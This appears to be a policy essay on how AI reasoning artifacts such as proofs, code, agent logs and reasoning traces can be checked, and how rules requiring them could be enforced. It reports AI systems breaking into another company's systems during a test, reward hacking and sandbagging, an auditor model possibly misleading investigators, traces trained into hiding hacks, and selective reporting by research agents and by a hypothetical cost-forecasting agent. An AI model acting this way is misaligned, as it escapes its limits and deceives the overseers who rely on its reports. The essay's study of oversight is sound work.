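At the World Bank, Singh and colleagues built an AI reviewer for this second type of problem. It goes through more than 60 checks in a fixed order, looking for mistakes such as a merge that matches records incorrectly or a comment that describes a different method from the one in the code. In a small test package, it found all three errors of this sort that the team had planted. It doesn't run the code or open the data, so it complements a tool like Metacheck.

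Most authors would benefit from using both before they submit. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five packages checked by the World Bank reproduces as submitted. At the AEA, just 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their packages. If software removed the routine faults first, data editors could spend more time on errors that affect the results.

### Reading agent logs

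A checker can test code by running it and comparing numbers, but there is no such test for an agent log. Someone has to read it, and the logs can be enormous.

The best-documented case is an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw reasoning traces. The transcripts covered most of the relevant activity and were far more than outsiders normally see. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

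Nobody could read that much in the time available, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went toward other material and experiments.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. They also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because log excerpts made little sense without a lot of context. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI.

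False alarms are another problem. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as auditors of agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more cases meant accepting more false alarms.

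Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a share *q* of logs contains misbehaviour, the auditor catches a share *r* of those logs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged logs that are real cases is

*rq* ÷ (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 logs, with *r* at 80% and *f* at 5%.

| Logs with misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
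|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a person would have to read about 508 flagged logs to find eight real cases, and would miss two more in the logs that nobody read. If each log runs to millions of tokens, people could not read that much without further help from AI.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Making that estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If the auditor flags a share *s* of all logs, the share that contain misbehaviour is *q* = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). With the same error rates, if the auditor flags 12.5% of logs, the estimate is that 10% contain misbehaviour. The method is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. If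 only 0.1% of logs contain misbehaviour and the regulator believes that *f* is 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate will be about 14 times the true share.

An AI auditor may also share the faults of the model it is checking. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from another company would be an obvious precaution, but Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models judge others from the same developer more leniently.

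Outside auditors may not have much choice of model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to assess the logs in Hall and Thompson's test, though a different prompt might have worked. When METR's investigators ran into OpenAI's safety filters, the company switched them off for the investigators. It also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Without the developer's help, an auditor would have been far less able to read the same logs.

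## Which AI reasoning artifacts can be checked, and how?

Formal proofs and code are the easiest AI reasoning artifacts to check, because anyone with the files can run them. Checking structured claims, agent logs and decision records requires comparing them with other evidence. Reasoning traces are the hardest to check. Running the model again usually produces a different trace, and no available test can confirm that a trace includes everything that determined the answer. When Google accidentally penalised a model for the content of its traces, shortcuts appeared in the traces less often, but the model seems to have taken more of them.

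### Formal proof

Readers can check a formal proof by running a program such as Lean on it. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps, theorems it has already checked, or axioms, the basic assumptions it starts with. Lean is free, and the person running it doesn't need to understand the proof. They also don't need to know how an AI system found the proof, because a mistake in the search can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass.

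In October 2026 Eigner and colleagues had Claude prove in Lean that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the statement holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for *n* it also holds for *n* + 1. When *n* is 0, *n*³ − *n* is 0, which is divisible by 6. Moving from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 3*n*(*n* + 1), which is also divisible by 6 because either *n* or *n* + 1 is even. Lean checked this proof and two others in 19 seconds, and it checks longer and harder proofs in the same way.

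Anyone checking a Lean proof has to watch for two loopholes. Lean will process a file in which the author has written "sorry" in place of a missing step. Authors can also add their own axioms, including the statement they are supposed to prove. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Eigner and colleagues count a Lean result as a proof only if that list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and the file contains no "sorry".

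A pass then establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the claim. Eigner and colleagues summarise work by Bastounis and colleagues, who found mismatches between a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and its published Lean version. Their examples of faulty translation include an estimate with *m* + 5 derivatives where the text has *m* + 4, and a statement in which "odd" has become "prime", which Lean still accepts as well formed. A third kind is harder to spot because Lean gives the lower bound of an empty set the value 0, so a quantity that doesn't exist can look properly defined.

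How much a mismatch matters depends on where it is. If the final statement is right and Lean accepts the whole proof, the theorem is true even if an estimate along the way differs from the paper, but the paper's own argument remains unchecked. Eigner and colleagues therefore distinguish fidelity to the statement, which is enough for someone who only wants to use the result, from fidelity to the argument, which an author needs in order to know whether the written proof works.

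No program can find every unfaithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues proved that resolving the ambiguities in a definition written in ordinary language is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This result concerns the worst case, and an author can often settle a particular ambiguity with one sentence, but it means that a person has to stay involved. One project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean left most of the checking for meaning to other AI systems, and many of its formal statements turned out to be wrong.

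Eigner and colleagues suggest two aids for the person who compares the claim with the formal statement. One is to translate the formal statement literally back into ordinary language. The other is to change something that should matter and run the check again. In the example, replacing 6 with 12 should make the proof fail, since 2³ − 2 is 6, which isn't divisible by 12. If the check still passed, it would not be testing the claim. They haven't measured how many mismatches their procedure catches.

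Someone who knows the field has to make the comparison, but they only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Checking therefore saves more work for formal proofs than for any other artifact. The main limitation of formal proof is that few claims outside mathematics and software can be put in this form.

### Code with data

The test is the reproduction check that some journals already use. A pass means that the code and data produce the reported numbers. Anyone who has the files, the software and permission to use the data can run the check. It takes from a few minutes for an AI system to several days for a person with a difficult package.

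Writing new code from the description of the analysis is a stronger test, because it can expose mistakes that the original script repeats every time. Eigner and colleagues designed a tool that does this for statistics. An AI agent writes one version of the analysis in Python and another in R, both from the same written plan. The agent must finish both before running either, so it can't adjust one to match the other's results. The tool checks that both versions read an identical data file and compares their results number by number. For simple calculations, it allows a difference of up to one part in a million.

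The tool also limits the agent's freedom where the plan is vague, so the agent can't pick whichever option gives the more attractive answer. If the plan doesn't name a significance level, for instance, the agent must use 5%. If it doesn't say which family of statistical test to use, the agent runs two and reports both.

Agreement between the two versions makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the plan was sensible. The same AI writes both versions, so it could also misread the plan the same way twice. Eigner and colleagues have described this tool but not yet evaluated it.

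### Structured claims

Bańka and Chudziak define a reasoning artifact as a pair

*r* = (*c*, *t*),

where *c* is a set of claims that a program can at least partly check and *t* is a short explanation. In their experiments, an AI trader proposes a financial trade to an AI risk manager. The claims state the purpose of the trade, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. The explanation averages 17 or 18 words. A program can test the second claim by comparing one number with another, but it would have great difficulty testing a paragraph about why the trade is prudent.

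Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. About half of the proposals were borderline cases that came within 8% of a limit without breaking it, so the right decision was to approve them. The risk manager approved at most about 9% of these cases without structured claims and about 96% or more with structured claims. In every test, at most 1.2% of the proposals it approved broke a limit.

The researchers had instructed the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that came without claims, so most of the difference follows from that rule. Approval was just as high when the risk manager audited nothing. The experiment also had no group of traders limited to free-text explanations, so it can't show that the structure helped more than the extra information did.

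Fear of an audit doesn't seem to explain why so few bad proposals got through, either. In one test, the trader gained 2 points if a bad proposal was accepted and lost 1 if it was caught. Under the model of misreporting described earlier, honesty is the better strategy only if the chance of getting caught is at least two thirds. The risk manager audited just 30% of proposals, so a purely selfish trader should have cheated. Yet only 0.4% of approved proposals broke a limit. The AI model playing the trader may tend not to lie, in which case the result is weak evidence of how a company with money at stake would behave.

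The risk manager in the simulation always had access to the truth. In practice, a checker needs an independent source for each claim, such as the bank's own risk system. Once that source exists, a program can check thousands of claims with little effort. A pass establishes that the tested claims are true, but the check doesn't cover the explanation or anything the producer chose not to claim.

### Agent log

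A checker tests an agent log by comparing it with records from systems that the agent doesn't control, such as a mail server's records of emails or a bank's records of payments. Looking up each logged email on the mail server would reveal invented entries. To find omissions, the checker also has to look for each of the server's messages in the log.

Only someone with access to both sets of records, usually an auditor or the company that uses the agent, can do this check. Reading long logs is expensive even when AI does most of it. Passing the check shows that the agent took the recorded actions, but not that they were sensible or that the agent had good reasons for them.

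Logs can also show how a result was produced. *The more you automate, the less you see* examined two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research on their own. It found that such systems may take shortcuts, report results selectively or hide flawed steps in ways that are hard to detect from the finished paper. Access to the logs and generated code substantially improved detection. The study recommends that journals ask for both, along with intermediate results. It tested only two systems, so the size of the benefit for others is uncertain.

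A complete agent log would include every analysis the agent tried and discarded. This would fill a gap in the journals' rules, because a replication package doesn't show which analyses an author tried and discarded.

### Decision record

Journals usually don't require researchers who disclose AI use to explain which of their decisions it influenced. Trattner (2026) criticises this in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*) and proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that others can check those decisions. These decisions include the choice of what to study, which code can't document.

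Related proposals differ in what they would record. *Disclosure is not documentation* accepts a brief disclosure for grammar checking and other light editing. For more substantial uses, it calls for a structured record of the task, the tool or model, the type of input, the prompt or kind of prompt, what happened to the output, how a person verified it, and how the researchers protected privacy. *TRACE* (2026) describes a working prototype that links each instruction to the resulting code, table and checks, and to the person who accepted the work. If someone later finds an error, the team can look up which other results it affected. Work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it.

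A tool used on five research projects at UC Berkeley records whether a person or the AI proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the team accepted, revised or rejected it. A one-line disclosure that the team "used AI" would omit these details. According to UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, people and AI proposed decisions at roughly equal rates, and people corrected or overrode the AI in just over 12% of cases.

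The most useful test is to compare the decision record with the code. Data Analysis Decision Records (DADR) is a file format designed for this. People record their decisions and accept or reject them, and software then assesses whether the code follows them. In the wage study, a recorded decision to drop the rows coded 2 could expose the script that drops those coded 1 instead.

A decision record written before the code gives the checker something independent to compare the code with. DADR also lets people ask a language model to read existing code and list the decisions in it. This is a convenient way to document an old project, but if the code is faulty, the list may describe the fault as a decision, and the reviewer would have to notice it.

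Software can also check the form of a record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) supplies a standard format and four automatic checks. Its study includes 25 explanations from a European Commission database of decisions by online platforms. The paper's files are a good model for a replication package because a single command regenerates every number in the evaluation and fails if any output differs from the published version.

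A decision record takes little time to keep if people write it as they work, and anyone familiar with the project can read it. A record that passes the check fits the code and shows that a named person accepted a particular choice, though that person may not have given it much thought. As *TRACE* acknowledges, documenting the process doesn't guarantee better research.

### Reasoning trace

Readers can't check a trace by giving the model the same question again and comparing the two texts, because a language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one at random from several likely options. If the model had a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at every step, the chance of getting the same 1,000 tokens again would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can take another direction.

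The model may also have changed between attempts. The University of Göttingen's *why ai transparency matters* says that identical prompts can give meaningfully different answers after an update, and that companies withdraw old versions. OpenAI's GPT-4-0314, for example, was available only for a limited time. A different trace on the second attempt is therefore no evidence that the first was false. Running the model many times shows how stable its answers are, but not what determined the first answer.

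Faithfulness is the more serious problem. A trace can be clear, relevant and free of errors and still leave out what determined the answer. Suppose a user asks for a cost estimate and mentions hoping for a low one. The model gives a low figure, and its trace discusses only prices and quantities. A checker can test whether the remark influenced the estimate by running the model many times with and without it. If the estimates are higher without the remark and the traces never mention it, the traces have left out something that affected the answer. This test can show that traces are unfaithful, but it can't show that a trace is complete, because it covers only the influences the checker thinks of trying.

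Few outsiders can run even this test on full traces, because the leading developers withhold them. The test also takes considerable computation, because the checker has to run the model repeatedly for every suspected influence.

Training can make traces less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized shortcut-taking in the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. By the end, terms related to hacking were 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

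A rough calculation shows how misleading the traces became. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, as the associated features did. The traces would have contained mentions of about 89 of the first 100 hacks and about 80 of the later 126. Although hacking had increased, someone counting only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% drop, and someone counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop.

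In a comparable run where the traces were hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Other work suggests that the problem is wider. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in toy experiments that penalising a model for mentioning a cheat in its answer also removed the mention from its trace. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar training accident at Anthropic.

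A rule that rewarded reassuring traces could have the same effect as Google's penalty. If a regulator fined a company for suspicious phrases in its traces, the company could avoid the fine by training its model not to write them. Traces are more useful as leads. An investigator who reads about a shortcut in a trace can look for it in the code or the log, and the regulator can then base any penalty on what the system did.

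### One cost forecast, six artifacts

Suppose a ministry asks an AI agent what it would cost to give free bus passes to everyone aged 16 to 18, and mentions that it has a budget of €50 million a year. The agent forecasts €48 million. It assumes that 200,000 people are eligible, that 60% of them will take a pass, and that each pass costs €400.

The forecast has two faults. The agent's script counts only people under 18, but the policy includes 18-year-olds, so the number eligible should be 300,000. The agent also chose the lowest take-up figure from three towns that had tried similar schemes (60%, 75% and 80%) because it fitted the budget. With 300,000 people and the middle figure of 75%, the forecast would be €90 million.

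| Artifact | What a checker would find |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean confirms that 200,000 × 60% × €400 is €48 million. The proof would catch an arithmetic mistake, but there isn't one. |
| Code with data | The script prints €48 million again. Someone who reads it finds the condition "age < 18" and the missing age group. |
| Structured claims | The agent claims that 200,000 people are eligible, but the statistics office counts 300,000. The claim that take-up is "within the range of earlier schemes" passes. |
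| Agent log | The agent ran the calculation with all three take-up rates and reported only the lowest result. |
| Decision record | The agent proposed the 60% rate, and nobody at the ministry reviewed it. |
| Reasoning trace | The trace may contain a remark about staying under €50 million. If it doesn't, the budget could still have influenced the agent. |

The most rigorous check finds neither fault, because both are in what went into the calculation. A more ambitious formal proof could also cover the script and show that it counts everyone who meets the stated condition. If the formal statement repeated the script's "age < 18", the proof would still pass, and the mistake would go unnoticed unless a person compared the statement with the policy.

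If the ministry could demand only two artifacts, the code and the log would be a good choice, because together they expose both faults. Checking structured claims would reveal the missing age group with less effort, but only if the agent had to state the number of eligible people separately, because a claim that the cost is within budget would have passed on its own.

The ministry could test whether the budget influenced the agent by running the request, say, 50 times with the budget and 50 times without it. A clear difference between the average forecasts would show that mentioning a budget affects this agent's answers, though it couldn't prove what happened in the original run.

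None of the six artifacts can show that take-up really will be 75%. The ministry will learn that only after it introduces the passes.

### Where the comparison with replication packages holds and where it fails

The comparison with journal mandates is closest for code with data, since the files, faults and tests are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the script. It also works well for formal proofs. Lean's check is more conclusive than a reproduction check, but in both cases someone has to compare the artifact with the published claim. Structured claims are more like data availability statements. They are quick to write, and the journals' experience suggests that many will be wrong if nobody tests them.

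The comparison fails for logs and traces because they record something that happened once. The publisher Frontiers, in *stay traceable*, advises researchers to record their prompts, the names and versions of the models they used, and the dates. It says the work doesn't have to be exactly reproducible, as long as someone else can understand what the researchers did, why, and what they verified. This is a sensible standard for work that nobody can repeat, but it is weaker because a reader can follow the account without being able to confirm it independently.

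Preserving the model would make AI reasoning easier to check. An archive can keep an economist's data file unchanged, but customers who use a model over the internet lose access when the company withdraws it. A checker with the weights and original settings could at least use the same model to repeat the tests for hidden influences.

The journals also offer no close parallel to what happened in Google's training run. Training changes the system that produces both the behaviour and the record of it, so pressure on the record can hide the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Authors learn what editors like to see, and some adapt their packages to the checklist, but a journal's rules don't change how they think.

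A rule for AI could require developers to disclose an agent's discarded attempts as well as its final one, a stricter requirement than journals have ever imposed. Few economists could list every analysis they tried over several years, and a journal has no practical way to identify the ones they leave out. But software can easily record every attempt an agent makes as it happens, and disclosing these records would make selective reporting much easier to detect.

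## How should a requirement for checkable AI reasoning be written and enforced?

A good rule would make producers deposit their code, data and agent logs before anyone relies on an AI system's result, and have an independent checker re-run at least a random sample. Existing rules do much less. The EU's logging requirement does not apply until December 2027, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools has produced few public audits, many with gaps. If AI producers behave like journal authors, requiring a deposit would make the largest difference, and access to confidential material would matter more than the number of audits.

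### What existing rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes of the logs: helping to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting monitoring once the system is on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor how it operates.

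Article 11 of the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It now applies from December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 11.

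Neither article requires the reasoning behind a particular result. Technical documentation describes a system in general, and the logs required by Article 12 record events. A hiring system could probably comply with a log showing that it received an application at 10:02 and returned a score of 41 at 10:03, even if the log didn't explain the score.

*Management Science* already requires a different kind of record. Under its policy, revised in April 2026, authors must fill in a project page on the website AsCollected when they submit an article. They state which author did what and which data they used, including who cleaned and analysed the data. The journal hopes this will give people proper credit, expose misconduct and honest mistakes, and encourage authors to have someone else review their code. But authors don't have to explain why anyone made a particular choice. The policy also doesn't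 mention AI systems, so an author who had an agent clean the data could enter their own name.

Other laws may entitle people to some explanation of an automated decision. But an explanation written afterwards is not a record of how the system reached the decision, just as OpenAI's reconstruction of its proofs is no substitute for the traces.

### What happened under New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tools.

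The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as job seekers would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. If an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has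 no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers may also have a reason to keep an unflattering audit private. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. Rules for AI records could create the same incentive if a log can be used to sue the company that publishes it.

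The audits that do exist are hard to find and often incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. Employers, vendors and auditors had published these in 44 reports by November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors erased earlier results by posting the new year's audit at the same web address. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits lacked it.

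In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group, and the figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones.

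Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real cases, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit can follow the required format without showing anything about how the tool treats people.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department found one violation when it examined the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never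 reached the department.

If all 17 were real violations, the department detected roughly one in 17. The penalty under the audit condition would have to be about 17 times the cost of complying to make compliance worthwhile, even if the department reviewed every company's audit.

Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

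### A draft rule

The ministry that asked an AI agent to forecast the cost of free bus passes could be subject to a rule like this:

1. The rule covers every AI-assisted report that a public body uses to make a decision. The producer lists the report's main claims before any check begins.
2. For each claim, the producer supplies the data, the code and a log of every analysis the agent ran.
3. The producer deposits these files in a central register before the public body may rely on the report.
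4. On a clean computer, a single command must regenerate every listed number.
5. The regulator chooses reports at random for a full check and assigns the checker.
6. If some files must stay confidential, the checker gets access on a secure computer, and the register lists what is missing and why.
7. The register keeps an unchangeable copy while the decision has effect and for ten years afterwards.
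8. If a report fails, the public body can't use it until the producer has repaired it. Fines are for false records and repeated failures.

The draft requirement covers reports that a public body uses, because outsiders can observe that use. A body that used no AI would file a one-line statement saying it used none, so a missing record would be a clear violation. The producer lists the claims in advance because an AI system may otherwise replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Eigner and colleagues freeze the list before running any of their checking tools for the same reason.

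The wording should also be short. In *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (Hörmann, Myneni and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently read the policies of 171 journals and at first agreed on 75% of the questions about them. They agreed most on brief policies that a publisher applied to all its journals, and less on stricter ones. The link with strictness is tentative because the researchers thought of testing it only after they had started the analysis.

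**Artifacts.** Miske and colleagues' analysts reproduced the results of 91% of articles when they had data and code, and 73% when they had only data. This is only moderately strong evidence for requiring code, because the data-only group was small. Journals have not required logs of discarded analyses, so there is no journal evidence on them. Journals in many fields have little experience even with requiring code. Hörmann and colleagues found that 98% of materials science journals have a data policy but only 1.8% require code.

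The requirement should make producers deposit their records before anyone asks for them. For a study by Stodden and colleagues, a student asked 180 authors who had published in *Science* for their files, and 65 sent at least some. This is good evidence that a duty to share on request fails when nobody enforces it. An early deposit also prevents producers from tidying the record after someone questions the result.

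When *Behavior Research Methods* began checking for links, materials became more complete but not clearly more usable. This is limited evidence from one journal, but it supports testing whether the files work, as the draft requirement does. The single-command test suits numerical claims, but formal proofs would need to be checked in Lean and read by a person.

Producers are poor judges of their own files. At the AEA, only 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their data and code packages. That is strong evidence for an outside check, at least in economics, but it doesn't show who should do the checking. The case for having the regulator assign the checker rests on theory, mainly Colliard and colleagues' model of journals that lower their standards to attract authors. The theory fits New York's experience, where employers choose their own auditors and Gerchick and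 colleagues found one auditor that graded tools against various standards and had never published a failure.

**Exceptions.** Lack of access to data contributed to 88% of the failed reproductions under the *Management Science* policy. The result is solid for business research, though other fields may have fewer confidential datasets. The same policy lets authors propose a delay, and suggests up to one year for code and two for data. A ministry that has to set its budget next month can't wait that long, so the draft gives the checker immediate access.

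**Retention.** Minocher and colleagues found that the chance of recovering a study's data halved with every six years since publication. At that rate, less than a third of the data available at publication would still be available after ten years. The study covers one field and goes back to 1955, so files in a modern archive should last much longer. The finding is a reason to keep the files in a register instead of leaving them with the producer.

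*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* reached 96% apparent compliance by returning incomplete submissions. This is good evidence, though from one journal, that refusing to proceed works. Public bodies could similarly refuse to rely on noncompliant reports. A failed check can be the checker's fault, so the producer should have a chance to reply before any fine. The separate verdicts that Eigner and colleagues propose would help. They let a checker record, for example, that a file establishes something different from the claim, that the claim is too ambiguous to decide, or that an honest attempt to prove it failed.

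### Three rules applied to 1,000 reports

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 reports for public bodies in a year. A regulator could require producers to supply records on request, require a deposit and check that it is complete, or require a deposit and also re-run a random tenth. The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- If someone requests the records for every report, the results match those at *Science*, where Stodden and colleagues obtained files for 44% of articles and estimated that they could reproduce 26%.
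- Deposited records do as well as those at *Management Science*, where outside reviewers could use the files for about 71% of articles and reproduced 67.5%.
- A completeness check takes half an hour, which is a guess, and a full check takes ten hours, as at cascad.
- Audits do not change how producers behave.

| | On request | Deposit and completeness check | Deposit, completeness check and re-run of a random tenth |
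|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an outsider could reproduce | 260 | 675 | 675 |
| Reports the regulator has reproduced | 0 | 0 | About 68 |
| Regulator's hours | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |

Requiring a deposit adds 415 reproducible reports. Re-running a tenth of the reports adds none directly, but it lets the regulator judge how good the records are. Without that sample, the regulator would know only that producers had deposited files. If 68 of the 100 sampled reports reproduce, the true rate for all 1,000 is probably between 59% and 77%.

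If coding errors were as common as in Brodeur and colleagues' 110 articles, about 16 of the 68 reproduced reports would still contain one.

The next table shows how many reports an outsider could reproduce when one assumption is changed at a time. The deposit figures apply with or without the random re-runs.

| Changed assumption | On request | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Producers answer as rarely as medical authors who had offered their data (7%) | 41 | 675 |
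| The regulator can force every producer to answer | 591 | 675 |
| More of the data are confidential, as in *Management Science*'s studies without experiments or surveys (55% reproduced) | 260 | 550 |
| Software runs the files without repairing them, and 25% finish, as at Harvard Dataverse | 110 | 178 |
| The checker can use all confidential material | 260 | 953 |

The deposit rule does better in every row, but its advantage shrinks to 84 reports if the regulator can compel every producer to answer. The remaining difference then comes from file quality, since only 59% of the files Stodden and colleagues obtained were good enough. The comparison also assumes that someone requests every record. If people requested only one in ten, they could reproduce 26 reports.

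Audits might also make producers more careful, but under these assumptions the benefit would be small. Access to data plays a part in 88% of the 325 failures, so even if the threat of an audit eliminated every other failure, only about 39 more reports would pass. Giving checkers access to confidential material would add 278.

Audits would matter much more if many AI producers supplied false records, because a completeness check would miss almost all of them. Random audits are particularly useful against a company that files many reports. If a regulator audits a tenth of all reports and an audit catches 80% of bad ones, the regulator has about an 81% chance of catching at least one bad report from a company that files 20, and an 8% chance if the company files only one. Most journal authors publish too few articles for this to help an editor, but a large AI company could file hundreds of reports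 a year.

The regulator may not need to limit its checks to a tenth of the reports. Xu and Yang's AI system took under ten minutes per article. At that speed, software could re-run the 710 or so reports with usable files in less than 120 hours. The software would check only some of the numbers, and reports on other subjects may be harder to re-run.

People could then concentrate on the doubtful cases. Eigner and colleagues suggest sending a person the claims that tools disagree on, that have two possible meanings, or that the software could not confirm. They acknowledge that a claim every tool misreads in the same way will look fine. Human audits of a random sample of the apparently clean reports would catch some of these claims, so they would still be worthwhile even if software re-ran everything. Nobody has measured how many problems would be missed by dividing the work this way.

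### Objections

A company with three employees can't spread the cost of preparing files the way a large developer can. If the rule is too burdensome, small producers may leave the market or stop working for public bodies. Hörmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about materials science, where companies contribute a lot of research but often can't share their data.

A template and free checking software would reduce the cost of complying, and AI agents can log their work automatically. The regulator should also pay for the audits it orders. Exempting reports that influence only minor decisions would make more sense than exempting small companies, because a wrong forecast from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company.

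A rule on AI reasoning should also require each record from whoever holds it. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for the audit, although most of them rent their tools from vendors that hold the training data and maintain the models. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has the access a proper audit needs. Under a rule on AI reasoning, the small consultancy that wrote the bus-pass forecast should supply its script and agent log, and the AI developer should supply anything that only it can see.

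**Producers will supply useless files just to comply.** The evidence supports this objection. Datasets without labels at *Cognition* and randomly generated scores in New York show that people can satisfy a formal requirement without helping anyone check a claim. Requiring more documents would probably make this worse, since a checker would have more to read.

The best defence against token compliance is a test that useless files can't pass. If one command has to regenerate the listed numbers, a folder of unlabelled spreadsheets fails. An AI's log is harder to test, so the producer should mark the entries that support each claim, and the checker should compare a few of those entries with outside records. Some producers would still do only the minimum, but what they submitted would be usable.

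**The records will expose private data.** Agent logs can contain medical details, trade secrets and passwords. A central register of them would attract hackers, and promises of secrecy would not help people whose data had leaked.

The register should therefore hold as little personal information as possible. It could store the code, a description of the data and a digital fingerprint of each confidential file, while the file stays on a secure computer. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. This would preserve evidence of what the file contained without publishing it, although someone other than the producer should hold a copy of the file in case the original disappears. For less sensitive files, the regulator could adopt a condition from *Management Science*, whose readers must certify that they will use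 downloaded material only to verify the article. This discourages misuse by honest readers, but it won't stop someone who intends to steal the data.

Protecting privacy can make claims harder to check, as the New York audits with missing race and sex data show. Sometimes the checker needs a sensitive detail because the claim is about it. Giving the checker secure access is then better than deleting the detail, though it is slower and more expensive.

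The most serious objection to requiring reasoning traces is that models will learn to write reasoning that pleases the checker. Penalising suspicious remarks could remove the remarks without stopping the behaviour, as in Google's accidental training run.

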